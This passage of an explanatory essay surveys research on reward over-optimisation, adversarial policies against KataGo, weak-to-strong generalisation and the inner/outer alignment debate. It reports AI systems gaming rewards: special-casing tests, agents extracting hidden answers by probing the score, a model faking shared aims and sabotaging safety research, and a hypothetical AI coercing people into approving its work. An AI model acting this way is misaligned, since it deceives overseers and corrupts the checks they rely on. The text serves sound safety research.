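A language model can exploit the errors of a reward model in the same way. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose acceptability to people would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The untrained model gives the first two answers 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a feature unrelated to quality. If only the third answer has this feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

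Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Optimisation | Share of third answer | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which really is better. Stronger training favours the third answer. The reward model's mistake about that answer hardly mattered originally because the answer was so rare.

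Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To score any number of answers, they used a "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained a proxy reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxy. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. Penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour did not measurably improve its gold score at a given distance from that behaviour.

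The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model's answers have the same probabilities as before. If d is its square root, a formula that fits the gold score's gain is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and is back to zero at d ≈ 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In that study, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation also occurs when developers leave the language model unchanged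 and only select among its answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest average gold score each proxy reached, at any amount of selection, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root increases by only about 40 per cent from the smallest dataset to the largest, which has 500 times as many comparisons.

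Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Optimisation raises the limit only until K reaches log(1 + 2pM). If p were 0.001, then with 300,000 comparisons the limit would stop rising at K ≈ 6.4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,600 answers.

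The derivation assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any answer outside it. The proxies in the experiment did extrapolate, since they scored answers to prompts that were not in their training data, and the theory's close fit does not show that it explains how. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits the data almost as well. Aouad and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the gold score. In practice, developers who cannot judge the outcomes do not know when further optimisation begins to do harm.

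The loss past the peak need not be large, and most known examples of reward hacking are harmless. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong objective over outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and a moderately capable agent achieves valuable results. The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to designing agents that search for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest.

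### Go programs and encircled groups

Over-optimisation experiments begin with a flawed reward, but in Go the reward can be perfect because the rules determine exactly who has won. KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. Part of its network estimates the probability of winning from a position, and was trained to predict the actual result of each game. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations and uses these estimates to compare them. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

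Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and its training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a simple rule and retrained the attacker.

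The new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates positions. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

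The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The attacker also won a few games against two other superhuman programs without training against them.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings, initially 0.08 per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won again with a variation on the same method. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. First, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. Second, they built a new Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer,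 in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches.

| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on known ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of this practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
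| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, with a new attacker | Repeated attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence faced a newly trained attacker, so small differences between the rows mean little. The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But every program in the table still had some weakness involving rings, and the December 2023 version also lost 91 per cent of games at 512 visits to an attack that did not use rings.

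A perfect reward therefore did not give KataGo correct values in rare positions. According to Tseng and colleagues, the most likely cause is that KataGo learned by self-play. A program that plays only against itself may seldom build these rings, so even misjudging them severely adds almost nothing to its average error. More search helped because it can reach the capture itself, where the program no longer has to rely on its estimate.

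One difference between KataGo and an agent that plans where people cannot judge the outcome is that an opponent searched for KataGo's errors. KataGo's own planning led it into positions that it overrated, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this in the about three years that people had used the program. An agent without an opponent might meet such errors less often, unless its own search were wide enough to find them.

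The second difference is that developers can play out any Go position and learn the true result. They could therefore correct every weakness an attacker revealed, and protecting KataGo against a known attack took few resources. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it fully. Developers cannot correct a critic's values for thirty-year building policies in this way.

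## Experiments on learning from easier, weaker or incomplete feedback

To study how learned judgements extend beyond the available feedback, researchers usually take a task whose answers they know, withhold some of the answers from training, and use them to score the trained model. Most of these experiments test a reward model, a policy, or a classifier (a network that sorts cases into categories), and few test a critic.

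### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what a model can learn from a less capable teacher. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a large one for a future system that people cannot supervise reliably. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and OpenAI had pretrained the largest with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

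For each task, the researchers trained the small model on one part of the data with correct answers. It then labelled another part, making some mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. Separately, the researchers trained the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do, which they called its ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, shows how far the student gets from its teacher's accuracy towards this ceiling:

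PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In an experiment with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6 per cent of the test pictures correctly. A newer network reached 64.2 per cent after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent after training on correct ones. AlexNet's labels therefore gave it 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points it could have gained over its teacher, a PGR of 41.5 per cent. Another network reached only 60.7 per cent with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at about 58 per cent, because it reached only 63.7 per cent with correct labels. A high PGR means that the student came close to its own best performance, but it may still make many errors.

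The main experiments covered three kinds of task. In 22 sets of language questions, the student gave yes-or-no answers on topics such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. In chess puzzles, it had to find the best first move. In the third, it was trained as a reward model to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, using data that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR after ordinary training on the teacher's labels | Best improvement |
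|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the weakest teacher |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
| Reward model | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40%, but only with help from the correct answers |

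The improvement on language questions came from letting the student disagree with its teacher. Ordinary training uses the teacher's probability as the target. The new method mixes this with the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a probability of 0.3 of being true, while the student is fairly sure that it is true, so the student's answer is rounded to 1. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and training strengthens the student's own answer. Burns and colleagues chose the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as true, which suited these tasks because they had balanced the answers beforehand. The same threshold may not suit persuasive thirty-year forecasts, because nobody knows what share of them is true.

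The method also depends on the student having learned the right answers in pretraining. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text probably contained similar questions, whereas a future system might acquire knowledge that no one has written down. The photograph experiment partly addresses this concern, because the two newer networks had learned only from unlabelled pictures and still did much better than AlexNet.

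Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to training an evaluator, and it gave the worst results. To reach 30–40 per cent, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the replies without the ratings, then stopped training when its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, was highest. Someone without those answers could not have known when to stop. The experiment also measured only whether the reward model agreed with people's preferences. Burns and colleagues never trained a chatbot on its scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would withstand the kind of optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied.

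### When a student can copy its teacher

It may seem odd that a student trained to reproduce its teacher's labels should do better than the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

The paper measures errors by comparing the probabilities that the models assign, but the idea is easier to see with squared errors. In this version, the functions the student could learn are points in a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The truth is inside the region and the teacher's labels are outside. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest to the labels, and this point is always closer to the truth than the labels are. If the teacher's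 squared error is 0.10 and the squared distance between the student and the labels is 0.04, the student's squared error is at most 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06.

If the student can reproduce the labels exactly, the disagreement is 0 and the theorem guarantees no improvement. The same applies to a critic that predicts a reader's ratings from the reader's beliefs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the critic to judge better than the reader.

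Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the student could simply copy the teacher. They added the teacher's answer to each language question and asked the student for its own. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the method that encourages disagreement. In another test, they took correct answers to science questions and flipped some at random. The student became far more accurate than these labels because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the labels were equally inaccurate but the student could predict the errors from its own features, it did barely better than the labels. How much a student can learn from a teacher therefore depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes as well as how many.

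In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for systems more capable than people, because their students had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Even in these experiments, when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the reward model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it was learning the teacher's mistakes. The 2025 theory paper also recommends stopping training before this happens, and finds that the teacher's quality limits the result.

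### From easy cases to hard ones

Sometimes people can judge easy cases correctly but cannot judge hard ones at all. Burns and colleagues simulated this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty on the same scale as players. They trained models on correct answers to puzzles rated below a limit, which they varied from 800 to 1300, then tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. They were testing a policy, since the model chose the move.

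After this training, the models solved more puzzles overall, and often more of those rated 1500 or higher. But on the hardest puzzles, they did no better than the same models without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. In the language tasks, training on harder questions generally gave better results, even when the number of examples was the same and all the labels were correct. Large models still often did well after training only on easy questions.

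Two studies from 2024 had more encouraging results. Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to harder problems. The scores helped select better solutions and train better policies.

Sun and colleagues' result is some evidence that reward models can learn to track truth rather than belief, at least in mathematics, where the same rules determine whether easy and hard solutions are correct. On easy problems, most solutions that look right to a competent reader are right, so a reward model could learn to recognise either property from them. But only the ability to recognise correct solutions would help much on hard problems.

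### AI agents that searched for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of learning from a weak teacher (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Each agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, proposed ideas, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The teacher was a language model with about half a billion parameters, and the student had about four billion. The student had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, as a reward model does.

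The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the PGR. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. Suppose the student's own opinion, before any training on the labels, gives answer A a probability of 0.9 of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher chooses B 70 per cent of the time when B is better and 30 per cent of the time when A is better, the probability that A is better is

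0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

The student then trains on a target of 0.79 for A instead of the teacher's choice of B. The method estimates the teacher's reliability separately for different kinds of example and repeats the correction as the student improves.

Results on other tasks were mixed. The agents' best method worked for judging both mathematics answers and computer programs. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programs, because it relied on the student's untrained opinions, which were much worse for programs. The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, but it improved results by only half a point, which was within noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they had not drawn out the model's opinions well enough, because they had only asked it to choose A or B without reasoning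 first.

The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In programming, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Suppose there are 1,000 test questions, the teacher gets 60 per cent right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. One more correct answer then raises accuracy by 0.001 and PGR by 0.005, so an agent can tell from the change in PGR whether the new prediction was right. Tests on harder questions or questions from other sources did not expose the shortcuts in mathematics and programming, because the shortcuts worked on those questions too.

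A PGR of 0.97 therefore does not show what a student can learn when nobody has the answers. The student never trained on the hidden answers, but the agents used scores calculated from those answers to choose how to train it. Burns and colleagues also checked results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, though they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for the final tests.

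In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety rules. The best methods greatly reduced these faults in new situations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one idea. The study examined policies rather than evaluators, and the faults were ones that researchers already understood well enough to measure.

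### Reward that stops

When feedback stops altogether, an agent that continues to learn may unlearn what it was taught. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this in *Value Internalization*, using a simulated caregiver to model how children keep values they learned from adults who are no longer present. Their agent moved around a small grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward incurred a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 when the agent reached the green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes.

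An ordinary agent trained with PPO soon stopped going to the green square. Ignoring discounting, a four-step trip had earned 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver there, but it earned −0.18 without the caregiver, so staying put became the best policy. An agent learns the same behaviour when a developer enters 0 for a missing reward.

A second agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train a network that predicts the reward for a given state and action. When the caregiver left, the agent used these predictions in place of the missing rewards, and it kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. The network is a reward model, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not separately test the critic that PPO trains.

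They then tested whether the reward model worked in new surroundings. They trained agents for 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and let the agents practise for 6,000 more episodes in grids with five obstacles. They scored the agents by the rewards the caregiver would have given in 100 further episodes. The agent with the reward model did significantly better than one that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. It did not differ significantly from one that still received the caregiver's rewards, but with only ten runs of each, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

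Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reward model can generalise better than a policy because it has less to predict. Extra obstacles change the best route to the green square but not whether reaching it is good, so the agent can use the same reward model to learn the new route. But because reaching the green square was still good in the new grids, the experiment did not test whether the reward model would generalise correctly to cases where it was bad. If the caregiver had rewarded green squares because they contained food, and some green squares in the new grids contained poison, nothing in training would have given the reward model a basis for scoring those squares differently.

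The agent failed even in familiar surroundings when the reward model had too little training. With a twelfth of the usual data, the predicted reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. Instead, it kept walking around loops that the reward model overrated. Each time the number of rewards in the training data doubled, the model's squared error fell about tenfold, though the researchers could measure this only because they still had the caregiver's rewards for the test cases.

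In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached the green square, which required the first agent to move a boulder out of the way. The agent with a reward model kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that rewarding the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, which might seem more natural, would teach it to value moving boulders for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues analysed this confusion between means and ends.

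### Correct rewards with unwanted results

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when every reward in training is present and correct. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent had been rewarded for collecting the coin, but in training this always coincided with reaching the end. The researchers observed the behaviour of the policy, which had learned to go to the end.

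In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner looked for a similar failure using the same kind of problem in training and testing. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The model could pass that test only by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the wrong answer for that test's input.

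The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it special-cased 28 per cent of the time. They then sampled up to ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones, which left 146 training examples. A language model did most of the filtering, but the researchers also read many of the examples and removed two or three special-cased solutions it had missed. Finally, they deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the examples and trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate the honest solutions.

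On new problems from the same collection, the model special-cased significantly more often than before. When trained on its honest solutions with the instruction left in, it special-cased less often. The experiment tested a policy that learned by imitating selected examples instead of from a numerical reward, so the "perfect labels" were the decisions about which solutions to keep.

A likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. In one problem, it had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition that would satisfy the test, then wrote a correct program. Only the program determined whether an example was selected, so training also reinforced the thought of special-casing the test. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them.

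The effect varied between models. Training on the same examples without the instruction also made GPT-4o special-case more often. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often special-cased before training, did so less afterwards. Every model still special-cased more when trained without the instruction than with it. Azarbal and colleagues do not think this mechanism explains why leading models exploit their rewards today.

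Turner took the result as support for his view that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, rather than installing the reward as the system's goal. A commenter on the post pointed out that the training and test conditions differed slightly, because the researchers had removed special-cased solutions only from the training examples. Another commenter noted that the result supports a narrower claim than Turner's, namely that a model trained on written reasoning about special-casing will produce more of that reasoning. The result leaves open whether training also strengthens computations that do not appear in the text. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would help to answer this, and Azarbal agreed that the experiment would be valuable.

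Changing the instructions can also reduce misbehaviour without correcting the reward. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers as if the instructions had permitted misbehaviour. This reduced special-casing, flattery and attempts to overwrite the code that scored the model, even though the training signal still mistakenly favoured them. It also reduced a model's tendency to satisfy the evaluation criteria at the expense of good answers.

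### When the reward itself can be exploited

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that unwanted behaviour can spread well beyond the tasks on which a model learned to cheat. They gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. Unlike the reward in CoinRun, the reward in this study could be exploited, and the model learned to exploit it. Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking.

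In later tests, the policy pretended to share its developers' aims in 50 per cent of responses in one test, and sabotaged research on AI safety in 12 per cent of cases in another. Nobody had trained it directly to do either. A reward for passing programming tests doesn't determine how a model should behave when someone asks about its aims, so these results depended on how the model generalised from cheating.

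The context in which cheating was rewarded made a large difference to how the model generalised. When the researchers added a training instruction that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model cheated just as often but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose at about the time models began to exploit their rewards, and did not rise in models that never learned to do so. Inoculation prompting again reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never cheated. The study also trained a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model then defended this belief in debates and under hostile questioning, and judged its own cheating more favourably, but it still became misaligned.

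*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways of cheating in unfamiliar tasks, but did not become more broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model did, possibly because they had first taught it about reward hacking.

### Hidden answers and missing answers

In all of these experiments, the researchers either had the answers they withheld or could recognise the behaviour they wanted to avoid. The experiments imitated cases that people cannot judge, but did not include any. Calculating PGR requires correct answers to measure the teacher's and the student's accuracy, and to train the model that sets the ceiling. Without such answers, a developer whose student disagreed with its teacher about a building policy could not tell whether the student had corrected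 a mistake of the teacher's or made a new one.

A more realistic test can reduce the difference. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests training AI research agents with different substitutes for a true measure of success, then testing them on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. Similarly, researchers could train a system only on records from before 1990 and ask it to judge building policies from that year, because the effects of those policies over the next thirty years are now known. This would test long forecasts much better than chess puzzles do, though a system that passed could still misjudge policies unlike any from 1990.

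Burns and colleagues also list properties that developers could check for without knowing the correct answers. For example, a good student should answer related questions consistently and should need little change from its pretrained state. These checks can identify some bad students, but a value function that tracks what readers believe could pass both. Its answers can be perfectly consistent, and a language model pretrained on human text probably already represents what people tend to believe, so it may need little change to track those beliefs.

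After thirty years, researchers would have labels for a building policy and could calculate the PGR of a system trained today. They could not do this for a system that decides whether to run programs that might be conscious, because there are no agreed labels for training the ceiling model.

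## Whether outer and inner alignment remain separate problems

If there is no agreed answer for a new case, nobody can say whether a system judged it correctly. Yet Steven Byrnes defines inner alignment as agreement between a system's values and the reward, which suggests that every case has a reward to agree with. Commenting in April 2025 on *steve2152's Shortform* (2019), a page where Byrnes posts short notes, Simon Skade argued that this makes the division into outer and inner alignment a poor guide to very capable systems.

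Byrnes noticed that his two terms closely matched specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and wondered which names to keep. Skade objected that defining inner alignment as agreement with a plan's eventual reward seems to assume that every possible future of the universe has an objective reward.

### Skade's argument

Skade's argument has four premises:

1. People will want capable systems to do things whose results nobody can judge within a reasonable time.
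2. In such cases the system chooses by values that it has extrapolated from cases people could judge.
3. The past rewards fit several extrapolations, which assign different values to the new cases.
4. In the new cases, telling the system to agree with the reward does not settle which extrapolation people want.

If all four are true, a good reward and a value function that agrees with it are not enough to make a system aligned. Skade therefore wanted researchers to ask how a value function can generalise from the reward in the way people want, instead of how it can match the reward.

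Skade also mentioned two difficulties he considered more manageable. People give inconsistent rewards, but some procedure might derive a reasonable set of preferences from them. People also reward what they falsely believe to be good, but a system could compare its beliefs with theirs and flag the differences that matter. Neither remedy helps when people have no settled view, such as on which programs to run with vast computing resources, and his argument rested mainly on that case.

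### Capability or evaluability

Skade thought the division between outer and inner alignment might work for human-level AI and break down for smarter systems. But his reason is that people cannot evaluate the results, so the threshold is whether they can, which does not depend directly on how smart the system is. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, yet the rules give a correct result for every game. If an agent of ordinary ability advises on building policy, the results of its advice may take thirty years to appear.

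A more capable system is more likely to cross this threshold. People have more reason to give it work that they cannot do or check themselves, and it can think of more ways to do the tasks that they can check. If an agent has to design a better solar cell, people can judge the cell, but the agent may consider manufacturing methods whose side effects take decades to appear.

Several researchers think the hardest cases have not arrived yet. Evan Hubinger, first author of the paper that introduced the terms outer and inner alignment, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. He said reviewers sometimes needed a model's help with transcripts, but only because of their length. Jan Leike similarly said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still doing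 alignment "on easy mode".

According to *Alignment is not solved*, developers now read models' outputs when they create training data and measure progress. If they no longer understood those outputs, they would be trying to improve a score they could not inspect or fully trust. The post also reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks in 2025, although its author's team spent much of the year on them. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for did not benefit from reasoning.

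Skade's argument requires only that people fail to judge a result in the time they have. This is a weaker condition than the one Hubinger and Leike describe, and it can be met long before systems do things that nobody could ever understand. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators approved many wrong answers in the few minutes they had, but could probably have judged most of them correctly in several hours.

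Developers could also avoid the problem by letting a system carry out only plans that an overseer understands and approves. But, as with MONA, they would have to give up most plans like Move 37. The first premise is therefore partly a prediction that people will not accept this loss.

### Where the choice is made

The second premise usually holds by design for a planning agent with a critic. Byrnes pointed out that even a perfect reward function written in code would not guarantee that such an agent would pursue the right thing.

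A language model without a critic has only a policy to extrapolate. Much of Skade's argument still applies, because past rewards can fit several policies, just as they can fit several value functions. The question is then what the model will do in a new case, whether or not anything inside it assigns a value to the outcome.

Skade also doubted that the critic would remain in control of a very capable agent. At first he suggested that the part of the agent that proposes plans might come to contain an optimiser with its own goals. If this optimiser were smarter than the critic, it could propose plans that served those goals but that the critic would rate highly. The agent could then be dangerous even if the reward function was good and the critic had learned it accurately.

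Byrnes thought this unlikely. Programmers who build a separate world model would train it by searching for plausible models of the world, not for arbitrary computer programs. Searching through arbitrary programs would be a very inefficient way to produce a second planning agent, since the programmers would already have built all the planning machinery elsewhere.

Skade then described a more gradual process. Suppose the agent asks itself what its goals are, writes down an answer, and finds that it plans better afterwards. The critic will learn to favour such thoughts. If the world model is also better than the critic at predicting whether a plan will achieve the stated goal, the critic may learn to copy the world model's prediction. The agent would then be pursuing a goal stored as a belief in its world model, and the critic would do little more than pass on that prediction.

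Byrnes agreed with more of this than Skade had expected. He compared the critic to a big table that gives each part of a thought a good or bad score and adds up the scores. When a tired person thinks of getting candy, eating it scores well and standing up scores badly. A thought about one's own goals also gets a score, based on the rewards that followed such thoughts in the past.

If Skade's process occurs, the second premise needs a small change, because some of the extrapolation happens in the agent's beliefs about its goals. Skade expected these beliefs to roughly agree with the critic on plans the critic could evaluate, but thought they could generalise in many ways to other plans. Checking the reward function and the critic separately could then miss where the agent's goal had changed.

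### Whether new cases have a reward

The evidence for the third premise is strong. In CoinRun, the rewards fitted both collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level, and Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited data can leave the reward function undetermined. Skade said that several utility functions fit the past rewards. Byrnes agreed "in spirit but not in terminology", because such an agent's code contains no utility function, only a learned value function.

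Skade added that people have innate machinery that leads them to a narrow range of the possible extrapolations, and that a mind with a different design would probably end up elsewhere. Millidge argues that pretraining gives a model people's values through their text, which is a reason to doubt this. But the third premise can be true even if Millidge is right, because pretraining would then be narrowing the range of extrapolations in a way that the rewards could not.

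Byrnes mainly disagreed with the fourth premise. He was imagining an agent like AlphaZero, whose source code contains an explicit reward function that anyone can run on a position the agent has never seen. For such an agent, "agrees with the reward" has a definite meaning. For example, when KataGo overrated its chances in positions with large rings, it was wrong about a result that the rules determined.

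When the reward comes from people, the code may only record a number that someone enters. The code is still explicit, but the number it would record in a new case depends on who gives the rating, when they give it and what the agent has done to them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a hypothetical example in January 2023. An AI writes changes to a computer program and earns a reward when human programmers accept them as useful. During training, the programmers never make a mistake. Later, the AI sets up farms where it forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes.

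Let w be the value that the designers would give this outcome, r its reward and V the value that the AI gives it. The total error splits into an inner and an outer part:

V − w = (V − r) + (r − w)

Suppose w is 0 and V is 1. The reward could be either of two things that always agreed during training.

| What counts as the reward | r | Inner error, V − r | Outer error, r − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's judgement that the change is useful | 0 | 1 | 0 |
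| The programmer's acceptance of the change | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI, its training and its behaviour are the same in both rows, so whether the failure is inner or outer depends only on the choice of r. A commenter on Shah's post said that developers often do know what reward they would have given, since they can run the reward model or ask the people who supplied the labels. His own objection to the method was that a reward nobody gave cannot have influenced the AI, so it is strange to classify the failure by it.

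The fourth premise is therefore true in some cases and false in others. If people will learn the result in thirty years and can judge it then, the eventual reward is well defined, and a critic that predicted it correctly would do what people want. If the agent will have deceived them by then, the eventual reward is still well defined, but it would be a mistake for the critic to agree with it. When people have no settled view, they cannot specify r or w, so neither half of the formula has anything to measure.

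Byrnes also said that he used "alignment" in a narrower sense than Skade. In his sense, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its programmers intended, even if they intended something much more modest than satisfying humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. For example, programmers who only want a better solar cell can tell whether they got one without a theory of consciousness. This narrower definition removes many of the difficult cases, but the agent may still consider plans with consequences that its programmers never thought about and so had no intentions about.

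Byrnes said that Skade was mostly listing ways inner alignment could fail, or causes of goal misgeneralisation. That description fits cases where there is a right answer and the critic has failed to learn it. Skade worried that the name "inner alignment" makes the task sound like getting the system to absorb the reward, when it is unclear what that would mean far from the training cases. Byrnes said he would probably prefer the term "goal misgeneralisation" because it makes the concern more obvious.

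### An oracle that knows what is good

Skade had first argued that inner alignment would be unnecessary if the reward agreed perfectly with humanity's extrapolated wishes, but he soon gave this argument up. He imagined an all-knowing oracle that could tell the AI how good each action was. The AI could explore a little and always take the action that the oracle rated highest.

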